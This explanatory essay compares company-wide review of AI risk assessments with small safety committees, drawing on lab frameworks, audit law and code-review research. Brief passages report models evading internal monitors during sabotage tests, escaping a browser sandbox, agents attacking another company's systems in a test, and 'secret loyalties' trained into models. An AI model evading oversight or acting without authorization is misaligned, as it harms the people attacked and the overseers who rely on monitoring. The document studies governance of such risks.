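# Open Internal Review of AI Projects Compared with Small Safety Committees

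## How AI companies review risk, and what opening the review means

In open internal review, all or most of an AI company's staff can read a project's risk assessment and comment on it, before or after the company decides whether to go ahead. The usual alternative is a safety committee, a small appointed group that reads the assessment and either approves the project or advises the executive who does. Both are meant to catch mistakes in documents that a company writes about its own products, often with a launch date approaching. People who favour open review expect more readers to find more errors, while those who favour committees worry that each of several hundred readers will leave the checking to somebody else, and that authors will write less frankly for so large an audience.

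### What a risk assessment contains

A risk assessment is a written judgement of what harm an AI model or project could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards against it are sufficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, splits the assessment into two documents. Staff first compile a Capabilities Report, which gives test results in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. If a model crosses a danger threshold (High or Critical) in one of these areas, staff also write a Safeguards Report. This report lists the ways severe harm could occur and the protections against each, gives evidence that the protections work, and estimates the risk that remains. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in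 damage.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote later to satisfy Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also commits OpenAI to record why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This record may be the most useful page for reviewers, because it shows them which assumptions to challenge.

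OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the public account of a model released on September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra, gives an idea of what a completed assessment looks like. It starts with capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so its staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

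The account then covers two ways the model could cause harm. A malicious user could direct it, or it could take unauthorized action on its own. On misuse, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to get a model past its restrictions), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On unauthorized action, OpenAI tested whether the models would take an opportunity to misbehave, in scenarios modelled on a summer 2026 incident in which its own agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

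A colleague could dispute nearly every step in that argument, including whether 91.5% is enough when an attacker can try again, and whether traps predict what a model does outside a test. Two days later, OpenAI added in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. This matters for the second route to harm because monitoring that reasoning is one of the safeguards. The 2025 framework also commits OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI says that it paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28. It is the reviewers' job to decide whether those steps complied with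 the framework.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier in a model's life, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would base this documentation on the "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument already used in aviation and nuclear power, though it treats that standard as an aspiration for now.

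### From draft to decision

It is not obvious from the outside who is responsible for reviewing risk at OpenAI. The natural candidate used to be its Preparedness team, which worked out whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways of containing them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and handed its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's answer that the team still exists, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that each subject has its own lead. That may matter more for review than whether the team keeps its name, because someone still has to consider risks across all the subjects, and fewer people now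 seem to have that job.

The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from different functions. After reading the Capabilities Report, the group can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. After reading the Safeguards Report, it can recommend deployment, request more evidence, or reject the safeguards as insufficient and propose others. It may also ask outside experts for an opinion.

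The group has no veto. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. That person is the named decider, meaning the identified person or body that must make the decision and answer for it. OpenAI says leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions.

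Other employees may request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, but they have no stated right to the underlying reports. The public gets an account at major launches, sometimes with redactions, which OpenAI says it makes to protect safety and intellectual property.

Employees can also raise concerns about violations of the framework or about its implementation, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate them. This process is poorly suited to a staff biologist who thinks the group has misread a laboratory result, because the biologist is disputing a conclusion rather than reporting a violation, and the framework has no procedure for that. This could change, because OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach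 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### The committees now in place

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. In late 2025 the committee had four members and could halt a release it considered unsafe, according to an Associated Press interview with Kolter reported by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. That is more power than the April 2025 framework gives it, under which the committee reviews decisions and the board can reverse them. Fortune (2025) quoted Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, as "cautiously optimistic"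 about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Staff matter because four directors without their own can do little except read what the company sends them.

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google (2026) describes separate checks for the many applications that use those models, including centralized risk reviews by experts. It also describes an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for AI that matches people across most tasks.) Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets further rules for the gravest risks. These rules require a governance body to approve a documented safety case before general release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Version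 3.1 added a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but finds that section thin, and objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Meta has rules for its decisions but shows less sign of a standing body to apply them. In a July 2025 scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Meta scored 75% for having defined protocols for go/no-go decisions, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 50%. For having a committee that advises management about risk, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 90% and Meta scored 25%. For having a board committee that oversees risk decisions, OpenAI scored 90% and the other two scored zero. The scores are more than a year old and reflect the raters' judgment,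 so small differences mean little, but the gap between Meta and the other two on advisory committees is large.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares company frameworks with the EU's AI Code of Practice. Signatories to the code promise to base decisions on development, release and use on whether the systemic risks are acceptable. They also promise to assign and document responsibility for owning, monitoring and overseeing those risks at every level of the organization. A company could keep both promises with either a five-person committee that meets in private or an assessment that every employee can read.

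### Four choices inside the word "open"

A proposal to "open up" risk review can mean several things, and a company can adopt some of them without the rest.

A company may let only the committee read an assessment, extend access to everyone with relevant expertise, or post it where all staff can find it, with or without redaction. Permission to comment is separate, so an employee may be able to read a finished assessment on an internal site but have nowhere to post an objection. A company may also impose a duty to respond, which requires the decider to answer substantive objections in writing. Without that duty, a launch can go ahead with a hundred comments unanswered. Even when everyone can read and comment, the company can still leave the decision to one person.

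| Arrangement | Who can read the assessment | Who may comment | Who must answer comments | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed committee | The project team, the committee and senior executives | Committee members and experts whom they invite | The project team, to the committee | The committee, or the executive it advises |
| Open reading with a named decider | All or most staff, after redaction where necessary | Anyone who can read it | The named decider, in writing | The named decider |
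| Fully shared responsibility | All staff | All staff | Nobody in particular | Staff collectively, with no single person answerable |

OpenAI's process belongs in the top row, though it is slightly more open because readers can request a summary. Google DeepMind's forum looks similar from its public description. Anthropic belongs nearer the middle because it has rules on sharing its risk reports with staff.

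Much of the disagreement about open review comes from people comparing different rows. The fear that nobody will feel responsible applies mainly to the bottom row, where no one has to answer and no one in particular decides. It applies less to the middle row, though readers there may still assume that others have done the checking. The fear of leaks depends almost entirely on who can read, so naming a decider does not reduce it.

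### Algorithm review boards in 2023

Hospitals and banks had committees reviewing algorithms before most AI developers had published a safety framework. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) gives the fullest description of these committees, based on interviews with 17 practitioners from companies, government, universities and nonprofits between July and September 2023. The researchers contacted 35 people, some through a conference on algorithmic fairness, and sought out those likely to take part in governance, so the sample probably leans towards organizations that take the subject seriously.

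Eight of the 17 described a review board: four in health, two in finance, one at a technology organization and one in government. Members included clinicians, biostatisticians, privacy officers and lawyers. Five boards relied on volunteers, and membership on the other three was part of the job. Some boards examined every algorithm, some read only the documentation, and one reviewed whatever developers chose to bring. Five boards could stop a project, by majority vote, unanimity, consensus or the co-chairs' decision, and the other three could only advise. A finance participant described nearly instant approval for low-risk models, while a health participant described a process of more than a year for tools that work with electronic health records.

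One participant's organization came closer to open review by requiring developers to present every algorithm in a setting open to its wider data science community. The findings cover this in one sentence and don't say whether people outside the board spoke up, whether anyone had to answer them, or whether the sessions caught mistakes the board would have missed. In the table's terms, this is open reading with the other columns blank. Another participant's board also had developers present their reports in person, to the board alone, but switched to written review when scheduling became too burdensome. Live sessions for a larger audience would presumably run into this problem sooner, while a document that people can read in their own time would avoid it.

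Four interview participants worked where one individual had the power to approve algorithms, and the main benefits they reported were speed and clear responsibility. The drawbacks participants listed were narrow knowledge, overwork, conflicts of interest, and disruption when the person leaves. Most of these drawbacks concern one person judging alone. They would matter less if that person had to read and answer other people's objections, but nobody in the study described such an arrangement.

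Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal AI governance. This fairly reflects what participants preferred, but it is weak evidence about what works. Nearly all participants struggled to say what success would look like for a board. Those who measured anything mostly counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, and two said they would like to track the mistakes review caught. Without that count, no one can tell whether a board catches more mistakes than an open forum would. Thirteen of the 17 participants also named tension with profit as a challenge, and letting more people read the review file would not remove that pressure.

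To compare open and closed review directly, a company would have to assign similar AI projects to each at random and count the serious faults that each let through. Without such a trial, the evidence has to come from a few episodes inside AI companies and from fields with longer records, such as software code review and research ethics boards. Software has especially good data, but a programmer who finds a bug can usually prove it by running the code, while a reader who thinks that 91.5% is too low has no such test and may learn who was right only after release.

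## Three positions on who should review AI projects

The most forceful advocates of openness at AI companies mostly want companies to be open with the public, and the most detailed work on committees does not compare them with company-wide review. Anyone comparing the two therefore has to use arguments made for slightly different purposes, some of which apply better than others. A third position is to let many people read about a project but leave the decision to a named decision-maker.

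### Open review

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and now directs the AI Futures Project, a research group. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the group, he worries about a company that has built AGI and told nobody. He expects security rules to split such a company into silos, leaving only a few dozen people to judge whether the newest systems are trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and choose which concerns to dismiss. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations and concluded that the test was safe. He expects arguments with equally high stakes at AI companies, "only with fewer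 calculations and more speculation".

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their safety cases, keep them up to date, invite public comment, and let employees criticize them on social media without clearing the posts first. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much "brainpower" to the analysis. That figure is a guess, and most of the additional reviewers would be outside the company, since he also wants at least ten thousand external researchers to have access to models that companies are still using internally. Purely internal review would gain less. Going from ten readers to five hundred multiplies the readers by fifty, but most of the new readers would spend an hour on the document, while a committee member might spend a week. Kokotajlo accepts that the same few people would still make the decisions, after hearing from more of those who disagree.

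The case rests partly on the idea that knowledge of how AI systems run in practice is scattered. Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) that "insight is not evenly distributed", by which they meant that companies know things the public doesn't. The same could easily be true of teams within a company. An engineer who runs the monitoring system may know which alerts people ignore, while whoever wrote the risk assessment may know only that monitoring exists.

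A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives some first-hand testimony for this in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. The post describes compiling a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had supplied. Once the redactions were settled and more colleagues could join in, "a whole host of new considerations and framings naturally cropped up". The staff member does not say whether any of these changed the report's conclusions, which would be the most useful thing to know. Still, the small group consisted of specialists who had worked on the subject for months, and their colleagues quickly thought of things they had not.

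A second premise is that a committee sees only what somebody shows it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warn in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a company may withhold, overemphasize or misrepresent information, deliberately or not. It may also send material late or bury the important part in a long document. They suggest that board members develop a few trusted contacts among employees and cross-check what they hear. Open review does something similar on a larger scale, and nobody has to know in advance which employees to ask.

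Supporters also expect executives to find it harder to slant a document that hundreds of informed colleagues will read. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's rulebook for catastrophic risk, relies on such readers. Anthropic promises an external review if the public version of a report on its most capable models omits so much that an outside reader could not judge the conclusions. It notes that many employees will have the unredacted report and can raise concerns if they think the public version omits that much. For this to work, some of them have to compare the two versions and feel safe saying what they found. Executives might, however, respond to such an audience by writing more vaguely rather than more honestly.

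The last argument is that wide knowledge inside a company would make it harder for a few people to abuse their control of AI. Kokotajlo fears that a handful of people with exclusive control of very capable AI could use it to take over a government, and that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted. AI 2040, his group's plan for how governments should handle advanced AI, adds that a developer could train "secret loyalties" into a model so that it covertly serves particular people. But people plotting either would leave it out of a risk assessment, so reading one is unlikely to reveal the plot. AI 2040 therefore calls for access to code, experiments and training runs. This is the weakest of the four arguments for letting staff read risk assessments, though it may be a good argument for letting more of them see how the company trains its models.

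Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would speed up the race between companies. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals would race about as hard anyway. People who still hold his earlier view can support internal review more comfortably, since competitors won't see an internal document unless it leaks.

### A small committee

Most of a company's staff don't have the training to judge a virology experiment or a test of whether a model will sabotage its operators. A company can appoint a small committee of people who have that training, clear them to read secrets, give them time to review each project, and ask them afterwards why they approved it. A few hundred volunteers who leave comments can't be relied on to have the training, clearance or time, or to answer for an approval.

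Schuett and colleagues discuss what an "ethics board" would need, using the term to include safety committees. The tasks they consider include overseeing model releases and supporting risk assessments. They expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. The examples they list had between 7 and 22 members. Larger boards can take more cases and examine them in more detail. Smaller boards find discussion and consensus easier, but a single member with a conflict of interest has more influence on them. Senior members are more likely to get management's attention, but junior people often do the actual work.

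Practice falls furthest short of the argument in how much time members spend on the work. A member could serve full-time, part-time for 15 to 20 hours a week, or for an hour or two as needed, but none of the external boards in the study seemed to require full-time work. The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers and other police equipment, had two official meetings a year. That may be enough to comment on a policy, but it is not enough to check the evidence for a model that the company wants to release next month. Schuett and colleagues think full-time members would understand both the cases and the company better, but expect them to be expensive and hard to find.

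A committee's powers depend largely on whether it sits inside or outside the company. Outsiders are more independent and can have a contract that makes their decisions binding, though a company that defies them is at most liable for breach of contract. Insiders get information more easily and understand how the company works, but management can disband an internal board, and its members have less protection if they recommend something unwelcome. In 2023 the only board with binding power was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content and does not approve AI models. Schuett and colleagues think binding powers would probably make a board more effective, and they expect many companies to refuse them for that reason.

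A board without such powers can still publish its advice, or its members can resign. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned in 2022, after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations made the disagreement public and left Axon without a functioning board. Open review can't easily provide this kind of accountability, because one commenter out of five hundred who stops commenting is unlikely to be noticed. Committees can also keep minutes and record votes, so that someone can later establish who approved what.

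Schuett and colleagues present their proposed board as an extra "layer of defense", but they warn that if other teams come to rely on it, those teams may assess risks less thoroughly themselves. This would be especially bad if the board has time only for a quick check. A committee can thus diffuse responsibility among everyone who isn't on it, a problem critics usually associate with open review. Schuett and colleagues think clear expectations and suitable incentives would reduce the problem.

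The case for a committee therefore depends on its members having the right expertise, enough time, honest information and enough standing to be heard. Lacking any one of these can undermine the whole review. For example, even a brilliant committee will confidently approve the wrong project if the information it receives is misleading.

### Wide reading with a named decider

The combined position rests on three premises. The first, shared with open review, is that useful knowledge is scattered among staff who will share it if asked. The second, shared with the committee position, is that somebody with expertise and time has to weigh what staff say and answer for the result. Staff as a group need not have good judgement. The third premise, which is new, is that a decider who has to answer objections will sometimes change course because of them.

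Anthropic comes close to this arrangement. Its experts draft the risk report, and the company then collects internal feedback, particularly on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The report and the feedback go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, who together make the final decision. They send that decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

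Anthropic shares the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all regular-clearance staff. The policy guarantees this wide readership only after the report is drafted, and does not specify how many people Anthropic asks for feedback before the decision. The CEO and the officer have a reason to take the feedback seriously, since it goes to the board and a director may ask about it. But they don't have to answer objections in writing, and an employee whose objection they reject has no right to learn why.

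Adding that duty would take time, though perhaps less than executives fear. Suppose 200 employees spend three hours each on a report, one in ten raises a substantive objection, and each reply takes half a day. That comes to 600 hours of reading and 80 of answering, or about 17 working weeks for one person. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, so it would do this two to four times a year. These numbers are invented, but even doubling them gives a modest amount of work for a large company. Delay probably matters more, because a two-week comment period holds up a launch by two weeks unless it can run alongside the last tests. If it does, comments on unfinished tests may be out of date by the time anyone answers them.

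Security concerns could also reduce the number of people who read a risk report. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry use some combination of strong internal compartmentalization, controls and monitoring, so that not even the CEO could bypass the rules on using them. These measures mainly restrict access to the models and the tools around them, so a company could adopt them and still circulate a risk report. But a detailed report on how the safeguards work is itself sensitive. The pressure to restrict it will grow as the models become more dangerous, which is also when Kokotajlo most wants more people to read it.

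### The same employer

In all of these arrangements, the reviewers work for the company or were chosen by it. Many own its shares, and after a few years most will have adopted its view of which risks are serious. AI 2040 says that employees who advise governments on regulation have "a massive conflict of interest". Employees have the same conflict when they review a launch that could make their shares more valuable.

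Adding readers doesn't fix an error that they all share. Suppose each reader's estimate of a risk is off by a common amount *b*, plus a personal amount that varies independently. Averaging the estimates of *n* readers divides the typical personal error by √*n*, or about 14 for 200 readers, but doesn't change *b*.

One employee who doesn't share a mistaken assumption may be enough to expose it, even if most of their colleagues share it, and a large workforce is more likely to include such a person than a committee that management appointed. Open review therefore offers some protection against shared blind spots, but less against shared interests, because the employee who sees a problem may also have a financial reason to call it acceptable.

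*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, predicts that asking researchers to write a safety case will put them in the habit of arguing that a model is safe, especially if they know the company would go ahead without a good case. Redwood prefers a report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. It concedes that the people writing such a report could still face strong pressure to play down their concerns.

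The natural reply is that insiders know things outsiders can't. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which had advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and during that time employees were almost the only people who could have objected.

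METR's experience also shows how little outsiders may learn even when companies cooperate. Its staff had to justify each question by its connection to misalignment risk, so they could not make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend of the post's author compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

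Redwood Research takes the reply seriously and doubts that an outside group would do much better than employees at companies with relatively strong safety teams. It still favours outside review, because reviewers without a conflict of interest have some advantage and because the best available outsiders would know more than the internal team at many frontier companies. It also argues that the public can more easily criticize a company for rejecting a particular reviewer than for its choice of people for an internal team whose membership may be secret.

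Redwood and the METR author both favour placing outsiders inside the company with the access of an employee, as one way to get both independence and knowledge. Redwood cautions that staff may tell each other less if they expect an embedded reviewer to publish what they say.

### External review and the Illinois audit law

Anthropic effectively concedes, in its rules for choosing external reviewers, that its own staff cannot fill the role. The reviewing organization, the individuals who do the work and everyone above them may have no financial interest in Anthropic, which would disqualify an employee who owns its shares. Those individuals and the people above them also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers receive almost everything, with redactions only for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic calls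 the process an experiment, and its minimum commitment covers only heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. Reviewers receive a report after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, though Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the external review before the board and the trust see the report.

Illinois will require some AI developers to undergo independent audits, one form of external review. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the audit rule applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or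 90 days after it first qualifies. California and New York have similar safety laws but do not require audits.

The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and be screened for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit covers the company's compliance with the act and its internal controls. The report must explain every deviation and recommend improvements, and the company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Failing to get an audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a bad report may be the stronger incentive.

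These audits will probably be better at catching broken promises than bad judgement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes them as confirming that companies comply with their own standards, but those standards are often loose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company frameworks between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%, and found commitments so vague that readers could not easily tell whether a company had kept them. The Illinois General Assembly's bill text does at least require a framework to cover how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. An auditor can check that OpenAI held such a review for Astra, but may have no mandate to judge whether refusing 91.5% of jailbreak requests was good enough.

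The act also places something like a duty to respond to employees on large developers. They must run an anonymous internal reporting process and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. However, like OpenAI's process for raising concerns, it is designed for reporting violations rather than disputing conclusions.

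An annual audit also comes too late for most launches. Somebody inside the company still has to find the mistake before release, which leaves the choice between open review and a committee where it was. The disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

- Do more readers find serious faults that a few specialists would miss?
- When hundreds of people can see a problem, does anyone speak up, or does each assume that somebody else has?
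- Do small expert committees reach sound and consistent judgements when they see the same evidence?
- Do comments and formal dissent change what the decider does?
- Do authors write more candidly about risk for a large audience, or do they leave the worst of it out?

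## Do more reviewers find more faults? Evidence from code review and bug bounties

Suppose a risk assessment contains one serious mistake, and every reader has the same chance *p* of noticing it. If *n* people read the document independently, they all miss the mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one of them catches it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 20% chance per reader, five readers catch the mistake about 67% of the time and twenty catch it about 99% of the time.

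Going from twenty readers to two hundred barely improves a company's chance of catching a mistake like that, but it helps a great deal when the mistake is hard to see. If each reader has a 1% chance of catching it, five readers catch it 5% of the time and two hundred catch it 87% of the time.

Committee members, though, are more likely than ordinary readers to notice a mistake. Five specialists with a 50% chance each would catch it 97% of the time, without taking up other employees' time. Open review therefore helps most with mistakes that nobody on the committee is well placed to notice.

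### Readers who miss the same things

The formula assumes that readers miss mistakes independently of one another. In practice, colleagues who trained in the same field and learned the job from the same people tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that half of all mistakes are invisible to anyone with a certain background, and that each reader with that background has a 40% chance of catching each of the remaining mistakes. Each of these readers still catches 20% of all mistakes on average, but a group of them can never catch more than half, however large the group is.

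| Readers | 20% chance each, independent | 1% chance each, independent | 20% on average, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 5% | 46% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% | 50% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 87% | 50% |

In the last column, a sixth reader with the same background would raise the group's score from 46% to 48%, while one with a different background and a 20% chance of catching any given mistake would raise it to 57%. A company adding reviewers should therefore care more about what each new person knows that the others don't than about the headcount.

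Reviewers who work from the same checklist can also miss the same faults. A paper listed in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* describes how researchers attacked two electronic health record systems in 2010. They found common flaws that exposed every user's login details and let any user edit any patient's records. The most widely used certification scheme relied on test scripts that would have missed these flaws, no matter how many certifiers ran them. A company that asks a thousand copies of one AI model to check its risk assessment would probably face a similar limit, because the copies share the same training.

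### Finding a fault and rating a risk

One correct reader is enough to find a fault. If an engineer notices that a test's answers were in the model's training data, it doesn't matter that 199 colleagues missed it, as long as somebody can confirm that the engineer is right. But rating a risk requires combining many judgements, because no single reader can establish that a 91.5% refusal rate is good enough, and averaging reviewers' judgements doesn't remove any bias they share.

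People who are good at finding faults may be poor at rating them. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) counts every software bug equally because the severity ratings in bug reports are so unreliable. It cites research on the Apache and Mozilla software projects, where a bug's recorded priority had no relation to how long developers took to resolve it. This was mainly because the people who reported bugs had far less experience than the core developers who fixed them. Time to a fix is an imperfect measure of importance, since a serious bug can be hard to fix. Still, a project can benefit from thousands of bug reports while ignoring the reporters' urgency ratings, and a company could treat comments on a risk assessment the same way.

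Larger groups also raise more false alarms. If each of 200 readers has a 10% chance of making a mistaken objection, the decision-maker will receive about 20 mistaken objections and perhaps one correct one, and it takes an expert to sort them.

### Enough eyeballs

Anyone may read the code of open source software and, usually, propose changes to it. The best-known argument for working this way is the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Meneely's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, quotes the longer version, in which Raymond expects that with enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. Many of the people Raymond had in mind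 were thus running the software and watching it fail, which readers of a risk assessment can't do.

The standard counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the web relied on. The flaw let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The faulty code was in use and open for anyone to read for about two years before the flaw became public in April 2014. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* quotes Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, as saying of this and similar failures that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". In the formula, *n* is the number of people who read the code carefully, and for some of the internet's most important software it was close to zero.

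Zemlin still supported openness, arguing that modern software had become very complex and that open source allowed a collective response. After Heartbleed, the foundation announced a Core Infrastructure Initiative to support software that everyone used and few people maintained. In effect, it responded to a failure of open review by arranging for particular people to read the code.

Heartbleed was not unusually slow to surface. GitHub (2020), which hosts much of the world's open source code, reported that security flaws often went undetected for more than four years before disclosure, while developers typically released a fix just over four weeks after someone identified the flaw. Raymond was apparently more right about how quickly flaws get fixed than about how quickly they get found. These figures reflect human review, since they predate AI systems that find software flaws unaided, as GPT-6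 Astra did during OpenAI's tests.

### More developers, more vulnerabilities

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law on Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Meneely's thesis covers 10,454 code files that developers changed in the 16 months before release, 284 of which had a security vulnerability. Of the files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. When the pair added two smaller projects, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark, they found that files changed by six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable, according to the abstract on RIT's list.

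Meneely and Williams's result is weaker evidence against Raymond than it looks, because they counted people who changed a file, and each of them could have added a flaw, which someone who only reads the file can't do. Heavily edited files are also riskier whoever edits them. The vulnerable kernel files had undergone 14.2 changes on average, compared with 4.0 for the others. Files changed by many people also accounted for only 9.5% of the vulnerable ones. The result is a good reason not to let 200 employees edit a risk assessment, but it is much weaker evidence on whether 200 should read one.

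One of their measures supports Raymond's view. Files were more likely to be vulnerable if several otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on them. Meneely takes this to mean that the groups were not sharing what they knew. If he is right, the remedy is more contact between teams, which open review roughly provides.

In 2014, Meneely and other colleagues counted actual reviewers, using 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers controlled for file size, according to RIT's abstract. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

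Extra reviewers are very unlikely to have caused the browser's vulnerabilities. Developers probably ask for more reviewers when code is difficult or has caused trouble before, much as sicker patients tend to have more doctors. The finding about experience has a similar weakness, since teams may assign experienced reviewers to particular kinds of file, but it is at least what we would expect if skill matters. It favours the committee, or a crowd that includes enough people who have seen this kind of fault before.

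Security flaws also differ from ordinary bugs. Another Chromium study on the list, from 2015, compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities and found that the files with the most bugs for their size were not the files with the most vulnerabilities. Serious errors in a risk assessment are probably more like vulnerabilities, because they are rare and finding them requires imagining someone trying to cause harm. But most research on code review counts ordinary bugs.

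### What review does for ordinary bugs

In modern code review, a developer uploads a proposed change to a website. The developer invites reviewers, the system picks them by expertise, or people volunteer after a general request. They leave comments, and the developer answers each one or revises the code. In Chrome's process, this continues until the reviewers are satisfied, and only then can the change enter the product. Code reviewers can thus stop a developer from proceeding while ignoring their comments, which readers of an AI company's risk assessment usually can't do.

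McIntosh and colleagues studied this process in three open source projects: Qt, an application toolkit, and VTK and ITK, which handle graphics and medical or scientific images. They dropped Android and LibreOffice because they could match only 2% and 14% of the changes to a review. For four releases of the remaining projects, they counted the bugs that developers fixed in each component in the six months after release. They tested whether review explained the count after allowing for other likely causes, such as a component's size, its earlier bugs and the number of people who had worked on it.

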